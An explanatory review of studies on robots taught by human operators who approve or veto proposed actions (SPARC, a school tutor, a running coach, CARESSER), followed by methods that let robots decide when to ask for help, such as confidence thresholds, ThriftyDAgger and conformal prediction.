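The order in which participants used the two systems made little difference. Those who used SPARC second rated its workload at 7.44, and those who used the rating system second rated its workload at 13.9. Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred SPARC, and half of all participants gave reasons related to control. Ten people thought the rating system was more natural, some because the robot seemed to think for itself or learn from its mistakes.

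One of the researchers also taught the robot five times with each system, using the best strategy available. The robot learned the recipe every time. Teaching took an average of 4.5 minutes with rewards and 36 seconds with SPARC. There were no failures with SPARC, but an average of 3.2 with rewards, because even an expert could not stop every bad action.

These differences are large, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from approving actions beforehand. Unlike the rating system, SPARC also let people command every action and rewarded actions automatically. People using the rating slider often forgot to give rewards or gave them inconsistently, and Senft and colleagues think inconsistent rewards were a major reason the rating system did so badly. To isolate the effect of timing, they would have needed a third group that could command any action but could correct the robot's own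 choices only after they happened.

The rating system may also have been at a disadvantage. In the experiment that introduced it, 12 of 13 participants succeeded, compared with 12.5% here. The original participants knew more about machine learning, and Senft and colleagues had to rebuild the system from its published description, with some details missing.

The recipe also suits teaching by commands, because anyone who knows it can click through the steps. The researchers acknowledge that a robot could simply replay those steps, but answer that learning removes detours from the demonstration and lets the robot continue from any point in the recipe. Even so, participants succeeded in only 79 of the 120 SPARC lessons. The experiment is good evidence that beginners teach better with commands and a veto than with a reward slider. It is weaker evidence about tutoring, where no recipe exists and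 the child keeps playing while the operator decides.

### Why children and patients need approval first

Senft and colleagues require any robot that learns among people to behave acceptably from the first session. A failed cake does no harm because the kitchen resets, but a child who loses trust in a robot may not regain it, and a remark at the wrong moment in therapy could cause distress. A person who approves actions in advance can also catch mistakes unrelated to learning, such as those caused by a faulty sensor that reports that a crying child is smiling.

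In the kitchen experiment, participants could have stopped every bad action, but they still had a median of three failures in their first lesson with SPARC. Senft and colleagues blame an unclear interface, since people had to learn what the robot's gaze meant and what their own clicks would do. By their last SPARC lesson, the median was zero. Operators should therefore practise elsewhere before supervising a robot with real patients.

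The operator also can't use a veto to correct a robot that fails to act. If a patient needs reassurance and the robot proposes nothing, the operator has to notice the need and choose an action, as in remote control.

### Choosing how proposals work

If the operator is distracted, a robot that acts unless stopped will make remarks the operator would have blocked, while one that waits for approval will leave the child without help. A designer can set the default separately for each action. For example, the robot could say "Well done" after a countdown unless the operator stops it, but always wait for the operator to press a button before ending a therapy exercise.

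Acting by default saves work only if the operator would approve more proposals than they would cancel. In the first minute with the 23rd child, the operator approved two proposals, cancelled four and replaced two. If she had let the good ones go through by passive acceptance, she would have needed seven presses, including one for a congratulation she initiated herself. If the robot had waited for consent, she would have needed only five, because she could have ignored the four bad proposals. A robot could therefore start by waiting for consent and switch an action to passive acceptance once the operator approves it more often than not.

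Silence is ambiguous under either rule. Senft and colleagues note that an operator who doesn't correct an action may agree with it, may have reacted too slowly or may not want to interact. In the kitchen, an uncorrected mistake earned a reward, which made the robot more likely to repeat it. Sometimes the robot got stuck moving left and right until the teacher intervened. The kitchen robot received a smaller reward for passive acceptance than for a click, which was a simple way to give silence less weight. The formulas published for the tutor give +1 in both cases.

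The best countdown depends on how quickly the operator answers and how quickly the situation changes. In the tutoring log, the operator took a median of about 1.5 seconds to answer. With the kitchen's two-second countdown, three of the eight proposals would have gone ahead before she responded. One was an encouragement she approved anyway. The other two were congratulations she didn't want, including one less than a second before the bird died. She might have answered faster if she had known she had only two seconds, but then she would have had less time to think.

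A longer countdown delays the robot's good remarks. The log contains 16 feedings in the minute, so praise that arrives four seconds after one feeding may seem to refer to the next. To reduce this problem, the software could check a waiting proposal against each new state and withdraw it if its expected reward falls below the threshold. This would need little extra computation because the tutor already reads the state twice a second.

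SPARC shows one proposal at a time. A short list is more likely to contain the right action, but it takes longer to read, and the robot can't act on it by default unless the designer specifies which option to use. In an invented example, an operator needs one second to judge a single proposal, two seconds to read three, and four more seconds to find an action by hand if none is right. If the robot's first choice is right 40% of the time and its top three contain the right action 70% of the time, a single proposal takes 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 seconds on average and a list takes 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2 seconds. If those rates rise to 80% and 90%, the single proposal takes 1.8 seconds and the list 2.4. A list is therefore more useful early in teaching, when the robot's first choice is often wrong.

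Senft and colleagues report that the tutor proposed actions so often that the operator sometimes had no time to judge them properly. In the published minute, a proposal came every seven seconds on average, and the operator's response times totalled 17 seconds. Refusals alone can't easily solve this problem, because each one counts against one action in similar states, and the software can propose its second choice half a second later. The operator cannot signal that the robot should be quieter in general by cancelling congratulations one at a time.

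Senft and colleagues suggest giving the operator some control over the learning algorithm. This could be a slider for the threshold or a minimum gap between proposals. A five-second gap would have prevented the tutor from proposing a second congratulation three seconds after the previous one. But the robot might also miss the best moment for a hint because it had just proposed something trivial.

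### When a language model writes the proposal

Senft and colleagues compare SPARC to predictive text on a phone, which suggests words while the user controls the message. A language model can extend this to whole replies by drafting what the robot could say next. The operator then approves the draft, edits it or replaces it. The robot is no longer limited to a fixed list of actions, which is a serious restriction in conversation. The SPARC experiments don't show how well this approach works, because their robots chose from fixed lists.

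The first difficulty is that reading takes time. An operator recognises "congratulate" at a glance but has to read a new sentence to the end, since the last few words may be hurtful. An operator who reads four words a second needs five seconds to check a 20-word reply, on top of the time the model needs to write it. In the Furhat study, silences of nearly that length went with much lower ratings of the robot.

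Approving one sentence at a time would shorten the wait. If the reply consists of two ten-word sentences, the operator can approve the first after 2.5 seconds. The robot then takes four seconds to say that sentence at 2.5 words a second, which gives the operator enough time to check the second. However, the robot may stop halfway through a reply if the operator rejects the second sentence.

A fixed countdown is unsafe when drafts vary in length. Two seconds is enough to read eight words at this speed, so the robot would send a longer reply before the operator had finished reading it. The countdown should grow with the length of the draft, or the robot should wait for the operator's consent.

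Editing a proposal causes a longer delay than approving it, as typing did for the operators of the Furhat robot. A designer could avoid this delay by having the operator approve only the intention, such as "ask how it is going", and letting the model choose the words. SPARC's algorithm could still learn when to use each intention. But nobody would read the words before the robot said them, and the wording itself may need checking when the robot is talking to a child or patient.

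Edits are also harder to learn from than choices on a list. The tutor's algorithm looks for an earlier decision about the same action, but there may be none for a newly written sentence. The system could instead store the draft and the edited version as a pair and learn that the operator preferred the second, much as the correction methods for robot arms compare behaviour before and after an intervention. However, the pair would not show whether the operator had fixed a harmful mistake or merely disliked a word.

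The share of drafts that the operator approves unchanged is a measure of progress, but it also rises when the operator stops reading the drafts. Logging how long the operator takes to approve each draft helps to distinguish real progress from careless approval, because an operator who approves a 20-word reply after one second has almost certainly not read it.

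## Field studies of robots taught on the job

In SPARC's early trials, people taught a virtual robot in a kitchen and a robot that tutored another robot. Senft and colleagues then took the food-chain tutor into two primary schools in Plymouth, England. They wanted to know whether a person could teach it while it worked with children, and how it would behave once that person stopped teaching it. They published the results in *Science Robotics* in October 2019.

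### The food-chain tutor at school

Seventy-five children aged 8 to 10 each had one session with NAO, a small humanoid robot. They played four rounds of the game, in which ten animals lose energy until they eat. A round ended when three animals had run out of energy. Each child took a test on the food web before the first round, after the second and after the fourth.

Each version of the robot was tested with 25 children. The passive robot explained the game and then gave no help. A teacher controlled the supervised robot through SPARC. The autonomous robot used everything it had learned from her by the end of the 25 supervised sessions, and its software accepted every proposed action after a short delay. The supervised sessions therefore had to come before the autonomous ones, while the passive sessions ran alongside both.

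The teacher was a doctoral student in psychology who knew little about machine learning. The researchers showed her what each button did, but not how the algorithm worked or what they expected to find. After she had practised in two sessions, they erased the robot's memory. During play she sat out of the child's sight with an experimenter. Her teaching took a little over three hours in total. She later became a co-author of the paper.

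### What the robot copied from its teacher

Policies that map 210 values to 655 actions are too large to compare directly. Senft and colleagues therefore grouped the actions into seven types and used two rough measures: how often the robot performed each type with each child, and how long after the child last fed an animal it did so.

The researchers report Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if the groups differ as if they don't, and a factor of 0.2 means the reverse. They treat a value above 3 as evidence of a difference, a value below one third as evidence of no difference, and anything in between as inconclusive. Unlike the significance tests in the birdbath study, this method can provide evidence that two robots behaved alike.

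Most types of action had their own typical delay after a feeding, and the autonomous robot reproduced the teacher's delays well. For the five types it used often enough to analyse, the Bayes factors ranged from 0.13 to 0.21, so the data were about five to eight times as probable if the robot's delays were the same as the teacher's as they were if the delays differed.

The robot did not copy how often the teacher used each action. The Bayes factor for a difference was about 51,000 for encouragements, 1,600 for reminders of the rules, 38 for congratulations and 22 for hints that moved an animal close to its food. Only the result for drawing the child's attention to something was inconclusive. Senft and colleagues suspect that the algorithm relied on some stored decisions much more than others, which could happen if the teacher had marked only one feature for an encouragement.

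The robot also avoided the types of action that the teacher hardly ever used. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm can't propose an action that nobody has demonstrated.

The timing result is also limited because the analysis treated the robots' actions as independent, although each group had only 25 children. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the analysis covered 1,216 actions by the supervised robot and 1,390 by the autonomous one, or about 49 and 56 per child. The delay after a feeding is also only one part of good timing, since a robot that congratulates every child two seconds after every feeding may have the right delay but still praise a child who was guessing.

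### More correct feedings, but no more learning

In each round, the researchers counted how many different correct pairs of animal and food the child found. Children found more pairs with the supervised robot (Bayes factor 512) and the autonomous robot (246) than with the passive one. The supervised and autonomous robots did about equally well (0.15). Rounds also seemed to last longer with the supervised robot, but this is less certain because the overall comparison of the three groups was inconclusive (1.04).

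The tests asked children to connect each animal to its food. There were 25 correct connections and 95 incorrect ones, so a child who connected things at random would get some right. The score corrects for this:

*P* = (*c* − *n* × 25/120) / (25 − 25 × 25/120),

where *c* is the number of correct connections and *n* the number of all connections the child made. A child with five right and three wrong scores 0.168. The learning gain is the share of the missing knowledge that the child picked up:

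*g* = (*P*after − *P*before) / (1 − *P*before).

The children learned a little from the game, and the robot's help made no measurable difference. The average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised robot and 0.14 with the autonomous robot, and the Bayes factor of 0.15 favours there being no difference between the three. Each additional correct connection out of 25 raises the score by 0.04. A child who starts at 0.168 with a gain of 0.12 ends at about 0.268, or two and a half more correct connections.

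The robot's hints may explain why the children found more pairs without learning more. In its most direct hint, the robot moved an animal next to its food, and a child who finished the move found a new pair without working anything out. The count of correct pairs therefore partly reflects how many hints the robot gave.

A passive robot is also a weak baseline. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a random or hand-written policy might have done as well as the learned one. A more demanding comparison would be a robot that replays the actions recorded with a different child. It would encourage and congratulate as often as the robot that learned, but without responding to what the current child was doing. If children found just as many pairs with the replaying robot, the timing that the other robot had learned so well would not have helped them in the game.

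### The teacher's diary

The number of SPARC's proposals that the operator accepted, the number refused and the number of actions the operator started unprompted all stayed roughly constant over the 25 children. A straight-line trend explained at most 9% of the variation in any of these counts. SPARC is supposed to reduce the operator's work by improving its proposals, which should raise the first count and lower the other two.

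The teacher nevertheless felt that her work became easier, and her diary helps to explain why. In the first three sessions, she concentrated on making the robot do the right thing and paid little attention to its proposals. By the third, she was cancelling all of them to be safe, and wrote that she was dismissing them "more than I actually want to". From about the fourth session to the eleventh, she looked at them more closely but still gave them little credit. In one of these sessions, she held back proposals to slow the game down.

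She began to trust the robot more from about the twelfth session. In the thirteenth, she noted that it often suggested good things and that she had been skipping them automatically. After many sessions she found the robot very easy to control, but said she still tended to stop its proposals even when they were valid.

So the work seems to have become easier because she got better at it. The number of accepted proposals depends on the operator's habits as well as on the quality of the proposals, and she could have kept refusing out of a habit formed in the first three sessions, when refusing everything was sensible. The diary is not a perfect guide either, since she reports accepting more proposals in the later sessions but the counts show no rise.

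Her habit may also have damaged the robot's learning. If each skip counted as a refusal, as the published algorithm implies, the robot stored a reward of −1 for actions she would have been happy with and became less likely to propose them in similar situations, leaving her fewer good proposals to accept. A "not now" button that cancels an action without storing a reward would prevent this, and would suit an operator who is still learning the controls.

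Senft and colleagues mainly blame the large number of proposals. They also note that these findings come from one teacher and that another might have behaved differently.

### A running coach over nine weeks

The tutor met each child only once, so its teacher could not learn what suited a particular child. But a fitness instructor sees the same people for weeks. *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which an instructor taught a robot to coach people through a running programme. The fullest account of the study is Winkle's doctoral thesis, *Expert-Informed Design and Automation of Persuasive, Socially Assistive Robots* (2020).

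The programme was Couch to 5km, a running plan from Britain's National Health Service. Its three weekly sessions build up over nine weeks from short runs with walking breaks to 30 minutes of continuous running. People usually follow it on a podcast. In the study, ten unpaid adults aged 26 to 60 followed it on a treadmill in a university gym, with a humanoid robot called Pepper beside them. One left after 14 sessions. Of the other nine, four reached the 27th and last session in the time available, and the rest completed between 22 and 26.

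The instructor had already spent 12.5 hours designing the robot's inputs and actions with the researchers. The researchers paid him his normal wage to attend the sessions. He stood or sat a few metres from the treadmill with a tablet, and could approve a proposal, refuse it or let it go ahead after ten seconds.

### Separate learners for action and style

The programme set when to run and when to walk, and the robot had to learn what else to say and in what tone. Winkle and her colleagues split this task between two learners. One chose the type of action, such as praise, a remark about the time left or a question about how the runner felt. The other chose the style, which could be positive, challenging, sympathetic or neutral. For example, a social remark was a joke in the positive style and a push to work harder in the challenging style.

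The style learner also set the tone of the fixed instructions, so "Run for five minutes" could be delivered reassuringly or as a challenge. It was therefore used even when the robot said nothing beyond those instructions.

Both learners used the tutor's algorithm with two changes. The instructor didn't mark which features mattered, so every feature counted in every comparison. Passive acceptance, where the instructor let a proposed action go ahead without pressing anything, earned a reward of 0 instead of +1. An action with a stored reward of 0 gets an expected reward of 0 when the same state comes up again, so passively accepting a good proposal made the robot less likely to repeat it in that state.

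The state originally had 20 values, including heart rate, speed relative to the runner's average, progress through the session and five personality scores. The researchers later dropped two measures of facial expression because the treadmill shook the camera. Eight of the remaining 18 values were fixed for each person, so states from the same runner tended to be more alike than states from different runners. This probably helped the robot to treat people differently.

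### What the instructor accepted and refused

In 151 supervised sessions, the instructor started 6,782 actions himself. Winkle also records his responses to 6,215 proposals:

| Response | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1,082 | 17% |
| Let through by passive acceptance | 614 | 10% |
| Refused | 4,519 | 73% |

The instructor refused the robot's proposals at much the same rate throughout the study. In session 17, the last supervised session that all nine runners completed, he accepted 27.6% of them, compared with 27% over the whole study. He also started 76% of the actions the robot performed in that session, although the number he started seemed to fall over time.

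The style learner was more successful. After about 20 sessions of the main teaching phase, he accepted every style it suggested for the running and walking instructions. This task was easier because there were four options and the programme had already fixed the timing. He may also have cared less whether an instruction sounded cheerful or challenging.

Most refusals seem to have had more to do with timing than content. In one runner's 22nd session, the robot spoke at 907 seconds and then stayed silent for almost three minutes while the instructor refused six proposals: a remark about the time, one round of praise, two challenges and two attempts to lean closer. None was obviously wrong. The instructor explained that on long runs it is sometimes best to let people "zone out".

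Refusing the robot's proposals could not teach it to stay silent, because doing nothing was not on its list of actions. When the researchers tested the policy, it proposed an action every time it received a new state, twice a second. Winkle says the likely causes include the missing "do nothing" action and the method for adjusting the threshold.

The similarity measure probably made the problem worse. The time since the robot's last action was one of 18 features, so changing it from a full minute to zero, with everything else the same, lowers the similarity by only 1/18, to about 0.94. A remark that the instructor had approved after a minute of silence would therefore still look suitable immediately after the robot had spoken. The tutor's teacher could mark elapsed time as one of two or three features, which gave it far more weight.

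Before letting the robot run by itself, the researchers limited it to one proposal every 30 seconds, so a programmer largely determined how often the autonomous coach spoke, although it chose what to say.

### Learned behaviour against written rules

The instructor also helped write a set of rules for the same coach, and he and the researchers revised these rules during the study. The runners did 49 sessions with this version. They knew they were comparing two differently programmed robots, but not how the programming differed.

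The autonomous learned robot's choice of actions was much closer to the supervised robot's than the rule-based robot's was. The learned robot's mix of actions also differed significantly (*p* < 0.01) between two runners who, in the instructor's view, needed different approaches, while the rule-based robot's mix was almost the same for both.

One man's rules differed a lot from his own decisions on the tablet, partly because he left some actions out of the rules. He could find no general condition for telling a joke, and a badly timed instruction to speed up could be dangerous. On the tablet he could judge each case as it came. In the 18 autonomous sessions that Winkle examined most closely, the robot using the learned behaviour told jokes about as often as it had under the man's control, but never told anyone to speed up or slow down.

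Winkle and colleagues conclude that learning produced more appropriate behaviour than the rules did. The comparison of actions shows only that the learned behaviour was more like the instructor's. The runners' comments quoted in the paper give limited support to the broader conclusion, because the runners praised how the robot developed over the programme, and the instructor chose most of its actions for most of that time.

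### What the runners thought

Towards the end, the researchers let the trained robot operate autonomously without telling the runners. The thesis reports 32 such sessions and the paper 28. After each session, the runners rated the robot as great, OK or not great. They chose "not great" after one of the 32 autonomous sessions and three of the 151 supervised ones. A three-point scale is too coarse to detect a modest decline, but the runners clearly still found the robot acceptable.

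Two of the nine runners noticed a change for the worse in their first autonomous session. One found that the robot repeated phrases and spoke at slightly the wrong moments. The other could not concentrate because the robot made long remarks during the last minutes of a hard run. A third runner later complained that it had asked twice in a row how they were doing. The other six gave no sign of noticing.

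The instructor's notes on the 18 sessions were mostly favourable. He was impressed by the robot's opening remarks and how it adapted to individual runners, but he often thought it gave too much praise. In one session, the robot said "not long now" with 30 minutes to go.

At the end, five of the nine runners described the robot as motivating, three doubted that it had made much difference and one found it annoying. One runner was sure he would not have finished the programme with a phone app, while another thought a voice in the headphones would have worked as well. Nobody followed the programme with a podcast for comparison, so it is unclear which of them was right. Winkle also chose not to compare running performance between the robots, because the runners were getting fitter and the sessions harder throughout.

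The robot coach's autonomy was limited in two further ways. The instructor stayed in the gym, and five runners said his presence mattered to them, mostly because it made them feel safe. The robot also coached only runners with whom it had already had at least a dozen supervised sessions, whereas the autonomous tutor worked with 25 new children. It is unknown how the coach would treat a new runner in the first week.

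Winkle suggests that the instructor may have refused the robot's proposals partly because he wanted to stay in charge. The person who taught the robot tutor had shown the same reluctance. If this is common, better learning alone will not reduce the operator's work.

### CARESSER: learning before the robot arrives

Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing CARESSER*, tried to avoid the problem with a system that learns from a therapist working with patients in the usual way. The robot takes over afterwards, and the therapist is never asked to supervise it.

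Andriella and colleagues developed their robot with a memory clinic in Barcelona for people with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The patient sorts numbered tokens on a board, for example by finding the five largest odd numbers and placing them in descending order, and the therapist helps as much as necessary. In preparation, the researchers watched a therapist work with 11 patients. The therapist had trouble finding the correct tokens because he saw the board upside down, and after about two hours he looked tired and bored. The robot can locate tokens more easily because each one contains a radio tag and the board always registers its position.

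The team defined seven levels of help from these sessions. At the lowest, the robot only tells the patient that it is their turn. At successively higher levels, it encourages them, repeats the rule, points out the row, the area or the exact token, and finally picks up the token and offers it. The robot has to learn which level suits the patient at each point in the exercise.

It does so in several steps:

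1. The therapist fills in a survey about each patient's abilities and then does the exercises with the patient while the researchers record both.
2. The software combines the survey and the recordings into two models. One estimates how the patient will respond to each level of help, and the other how the therapist will choose among them.
3. A simulator uses the models to generate many artificial sessions, because the real ones are too few to learn from.
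4. An algorithm finds a reward function under which the therapist's choices make sense, and computes a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. This approach is called inverse reinforcement learning.
5. The robot works with the patient, and after each session the software updates the models and computes a new policy.

The survey lets the therapist adapt the robot's starting behaviour to the patient without programming. Unlike SPARC, the robot then starts with some knowledge of what to do. However, nobody approves its actions in advance. This seems acceptable here because the robot only learns how much help to give. A poor choice makes the exercise too easy or too hard for a moment, which is less serious than a hurtful remark. Praise and reassurance follow fixed rules, and the robot calls the therapist if it can't fix a problem on the board.

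Andriella and colleagues tested the system at a day-care centre. Twenty-two older adults did the exercises first with a therapist and later with the robot. The researchers report that the patients' performance was steadier with the robot than with the therapist, and that the robot's help came to match the therapist's preferences.

The order of the two studies makes the first result hard to interpret, because the patients had already practised with the therapist before they worked with the robot. Practice alone could have made their performance steadier. The researchers measured steadiness because people are thought to learn best when a task is neither too easy nor too hard, but steadier performance doesn't show that anyone's memory or attention improved.

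### How the studies compare

| | Taught by | Compared with | Outcomes | Evidence of benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senft and colleagues | One psychology student | A passive robot | Robot's actions, children's play, test scores | More correct feedings, no effect on test scores |
| Winkle | One fitness instructor | The supervised robot and a rule-based one | Robot's actions, ratings, comments | Five of nine runners found it motivating |
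| Andriella and colleagues | A therapist who knew the patients | The therapist | Steadiness of performance, match with the therapist's preferences | Steadier performance, possibly because of practice |

The school study has the strongest design, with separate groups of children and a test of what they learned. It is also the only one with a clear negative result for users, probably in part because of that design. The coaching study has the most useful comparison for a designer, because writing rules with an expert is the obvious alternative to learning from one. But its runners switched back and forth between robots while their fitness changed, so it provides better evidence about the robots' behaviour than about their effects.

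The strongest evidence in each study concerns whether the robot behaves like its teacher. Behaving like the teacher is useful only if the teacher's decisions help. The supervised tutor did not raise test scores either, so a perfect copy of it would not have raised them.

The other weakness is that the study had only one teacher. Seventy-five children are enough to compare three robots, but one teacher's success is little evidence that another teacher could train a robot. Even if only half of all teachers could do it, a study with one teacher would succeed half the time. To test this, researchers would need to have several teachers each train a new robot and then compare the resulting policies.

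## When the robot should ask for help

The robot gym coach showed its instructor every action it proposed, and he refused 4,519 of them in 151 sessions. A robot could spare its operator much of this work by acting alone when it is confident and asking for help only when it isn't. The operator would not have to watch all the time and might be able to look after several robots. This works only if the robot can recognise when it is likely to be wrong and someone is free to answer.

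### What a request is worth

Let *p* be the probability that the robot's chosen action is right, *E* the cost of a wrong action and *R* the cost of a request. Acting alone costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average. If the operator always answers correctly, asking costs *R*. The robot should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*)*E* > *R*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *R*/*E*.

If an error is ten times as bad as a request for help, the robot should ask whenever its confidence is below 90%. This threshold depends on the action. A misplaced "Well done" might be only twice as bad as a request, so the robot should ask only when its confidence is below 50%. If ending a therapy exercise too early is a hundred times as bad, the robot should ask whenever its confidence is below 99%.

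Operators also make mistakes. If the operator is wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss from asking is *R* + 0.05*E*, and the 90% threshold falls to 85%. During teaching, the threshold should be higher because each answer is also a demonstration. If a demonstration is worth half of *R*, the expected loss from asking is *R*/2, and the 90% threshold rises to 95%. A robot should therefore ask more often in its first week than later, even when it is equally confident.

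### When the confidence is wrong

The rule works only if the robot's confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right. Suppose each error carries a penalty of 10 and each request for help a penalty of 1. A robot that reports 95% confidence in 100 decisions acts alone on all of them. If only 80 are right, its 20 errors add up to a penalty of 200, twice the penalty for asking about every decision. Too little confidence also leads to unnecessary requests. A robot that reports 80% confidence but is right 97% of the time asks about all 100 decisions, for a penalty of 100, when acting alone would have led to a penalty of 30.

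Engineers can correct a constant bias by comparing the robot's confidence with how often its recorded decisions were right. If it was right 80% of the time when it reported 95% confidence, the software can treat 95% as 80%. This doesn't work if the bias varies with the situation. For example, a robot tutor that has mostly met talkative children may report accurate confidence with them but far too much with a shy child. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a simulated car with a fixed threshold for asking for help, which did not ask before a safety violation but did ask while it was driving correctly.

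Some scores look like probabilities but measure something else. When the food-chain tutor gave an action an expected reward of 0.975, this measured how closely the situation resembled an earlier one, not a 97.5% chance that the operator would approve the action.

### Unfamiliar and ambiguous situations

A robot may be unsure what to do because it has never encountered a similar state, or because the operator chose different actions in similar states. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, test for these two problems separately. Their robot acts alone only if its confidence in the action is above one threshold and its distance from the nearest demonstration is below another. They set the distance threshold at three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. The distance test is needed because a classifier can be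 highly confident far from its data. If the demonstrations form a ring, for example, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle.

To set the confidence threshold, the algorithm trains on some of the demonstrations, predicts the rest and averages its confidence in the predictions it got wrong. It does this separately for each boundary between actions. If three wrong predictions had confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the threshold is 0.6. Nobody has to estimate any costs, but the robot would still make the third mistake without asking. Chernova and Veloso suggest using the highest value instead of the average where more caution is needed.

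They tested the method on a simulated car that had to change lanes to pass slower traffic. One author was the only teacher, and the simulation paused whenever the car asked for help.

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations | Time spent in collisions after training |
|---|---|---|
| By the teacher, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| By the car, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| By the car, with several adjusted thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
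| By the teacher, as corrections after mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| By the car with several thresholds, plus corrections | 703 | 0% |

When the car learned only by asking for help, it still had some collisions, typically when it merged too close to another vehicle. It was confident in these moves, so it didn't ask, and only the teacher's corrections eliminated these collisions. Corrections alone took about 150 fewer demonstrations than corrections and requests together, but the car had 278 collisions during training instead of 188. For a robot working with patients or children, preventing those extra mistakes would be worth about 150 more demonstrations.

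A robot can stay uncertain indefinitely when more than one action is acceptable. Chernova and Veloso describe a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, whose teacher sometimes goes left and sometimes right because both are fine. The robot stays unsure and keeps asking for help. A robot tutor would also keep asking if its operator switched freely between "Well done" and "Good work".

The same pattern appears when the operator responds to something the robot can't sense, such as the child's sigh. In that case the robot is right to ask every time, but if either action would do, asking is pointless. Designers can distinguish the two cases by asking the operator whether the other action would also have been acceptable.

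### A budget for requests

It is hard to quantify the harm of losing a child's trust, but an operator can usually say how often they are willing to be interrupted. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) starts from that limit on interruptions. It builds on DAgger, but the robot decides when to call the operator.

The robot asks for help when a state is novel or risky. To measure novelty, the researchers train several policies on different random samples of the demonstrations and compare their outputs, which tend to disagree where there is little data. Risk covers familiar states in which the robot often fails, such as when a ring is wedged against the peg it should slide over. A separate model estimates the probability of finishing the task from the current state, and the risk is 1 minus that probability.

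With a budget of 1%, the software sets the novelty threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it, and sets the risk threshold the same way. Since either can trigger a request, the total can reach 2%. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty led to a request in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, almost twice the budget in total.

After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot completed 73 of 100 attempts alone. HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to step in, reached 57, and behavioural cloning reached 24. Without either the novelty or the risk test, ThriftyDAgger reached 49. The operator in full ThriftyDAgger also took more actions, about 44 per training run compared with 20 for HG-DAgger, so some of the improvement may come from having more human data. When the trained robot could still ask for help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts.

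The budget protects the operator from too many requests better than it protects the user from the robot's mistakes. The robot asks for help in the worst 1% of states, however good it is at the task, so a robot that needs help in 10% of states will face most of those states without it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a target success rate and accepts as many requests as it takes to reach it. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that use a language model to plan. Suppose someone tells their system, KnowNo, to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The system proceeds as follows:

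1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each of the five options a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from calibration cases in which the right answer is known. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. With 19 cases and a target of 90%, the software sorts the scores and takes number (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, counting from the smallest. If that score is 0.7, the cut-off is 0.3. A robot that gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35 keeps both and asks. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, it puts the plastic bowl in the microwave. (These numbers are invented.)

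This works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when its score is ranked with the other 19. It has an 18 in 20 (90%) chance of landing in the first 18 places, in which case the right option passes the cut-off. A model with badly calibrated probabilities still meets the target, but the robot asks for help more often. In a test with kitchen tasks and a target of 85%, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L model and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters.

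The guarantee covers the average over all cases, including those where a person helped. It does not mean that the robot is right in 85% of the decisions it makes alone. If the robot asks for help in 67 of 100 cases, it acts alone in 33. The guarantee allows 15 failures, and all of them could be among those 33, so nearly half of the robot's unassisted actions could be wrong.

Ren and colleagues also assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases, that the person answers faithfully, and that the robot recognises the objects and carries out its plan correctly. The last assumption did not always hold in the kitchen, where the robot had the right plan in 87% of cases but completed the task in only 76%. If the robot keeps learning, its probabilities change, so engineers have to recompute the cut-off on cases it has not learned from.

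For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to any of the right steps. With a target success rate of 75%, a real robot arm sorting toy food completed 74% of its trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials, so a person had to be available nearly all the time.

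### Asking less often

Better confidence scores reduce the number of requests for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a system that first estimates what the person might want and then how well each possible behaviour fits. Its scores were better calibrated even before conformal prediction, and the robot asked less often.

Other researchers consider more than one decision at a time. *INSIGHT* (2025) tracks the uncertainty of a vision-language-action model over a series of outputs and learns which patterns indicate that the robot needs help. It was most reliable when trained on detailed labels, which take a lot of work to produce. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold by running complete tasks and counting the failures, because an uncertain movement may be harmless or may ruin the rest of the task.

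A robot can also ask for help when it stops making progress. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) calls a person when a separate model's estimate of task progress stalls. This estimate depends on what the robot has achieved, not on how its policy works, so engineers don't have to recalibrate it after each round of learning. In simulation, the method achieved more per unit of human effort than the alternatives. Progress is much harder to measure in tutoring, since a child who has done nothing for a minute may be stuck or thinking.

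*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) predicts whether help is likely to be useful, accounting for differences in operators' expertise. This fits the cost rule, under which an unsure robot should still act alone if the operator is no more likely than the robot to be right.

All these methods are for robots that move objects or drive. They are difficult to compare because a small change in the threshold can affect both the success rate and the number of requests. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report the intervention rate together with the detector and calibration data they used.

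### A robot at a train station

*A semi-autonomous communication robot* (2008) introduced a robot that called an operator during conversations with the public. *Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station* (Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2011) gives the results in more detail. For six days, a humanoid robot in a Japanese station greeted passengers, played with children and gave directions to 38 places.

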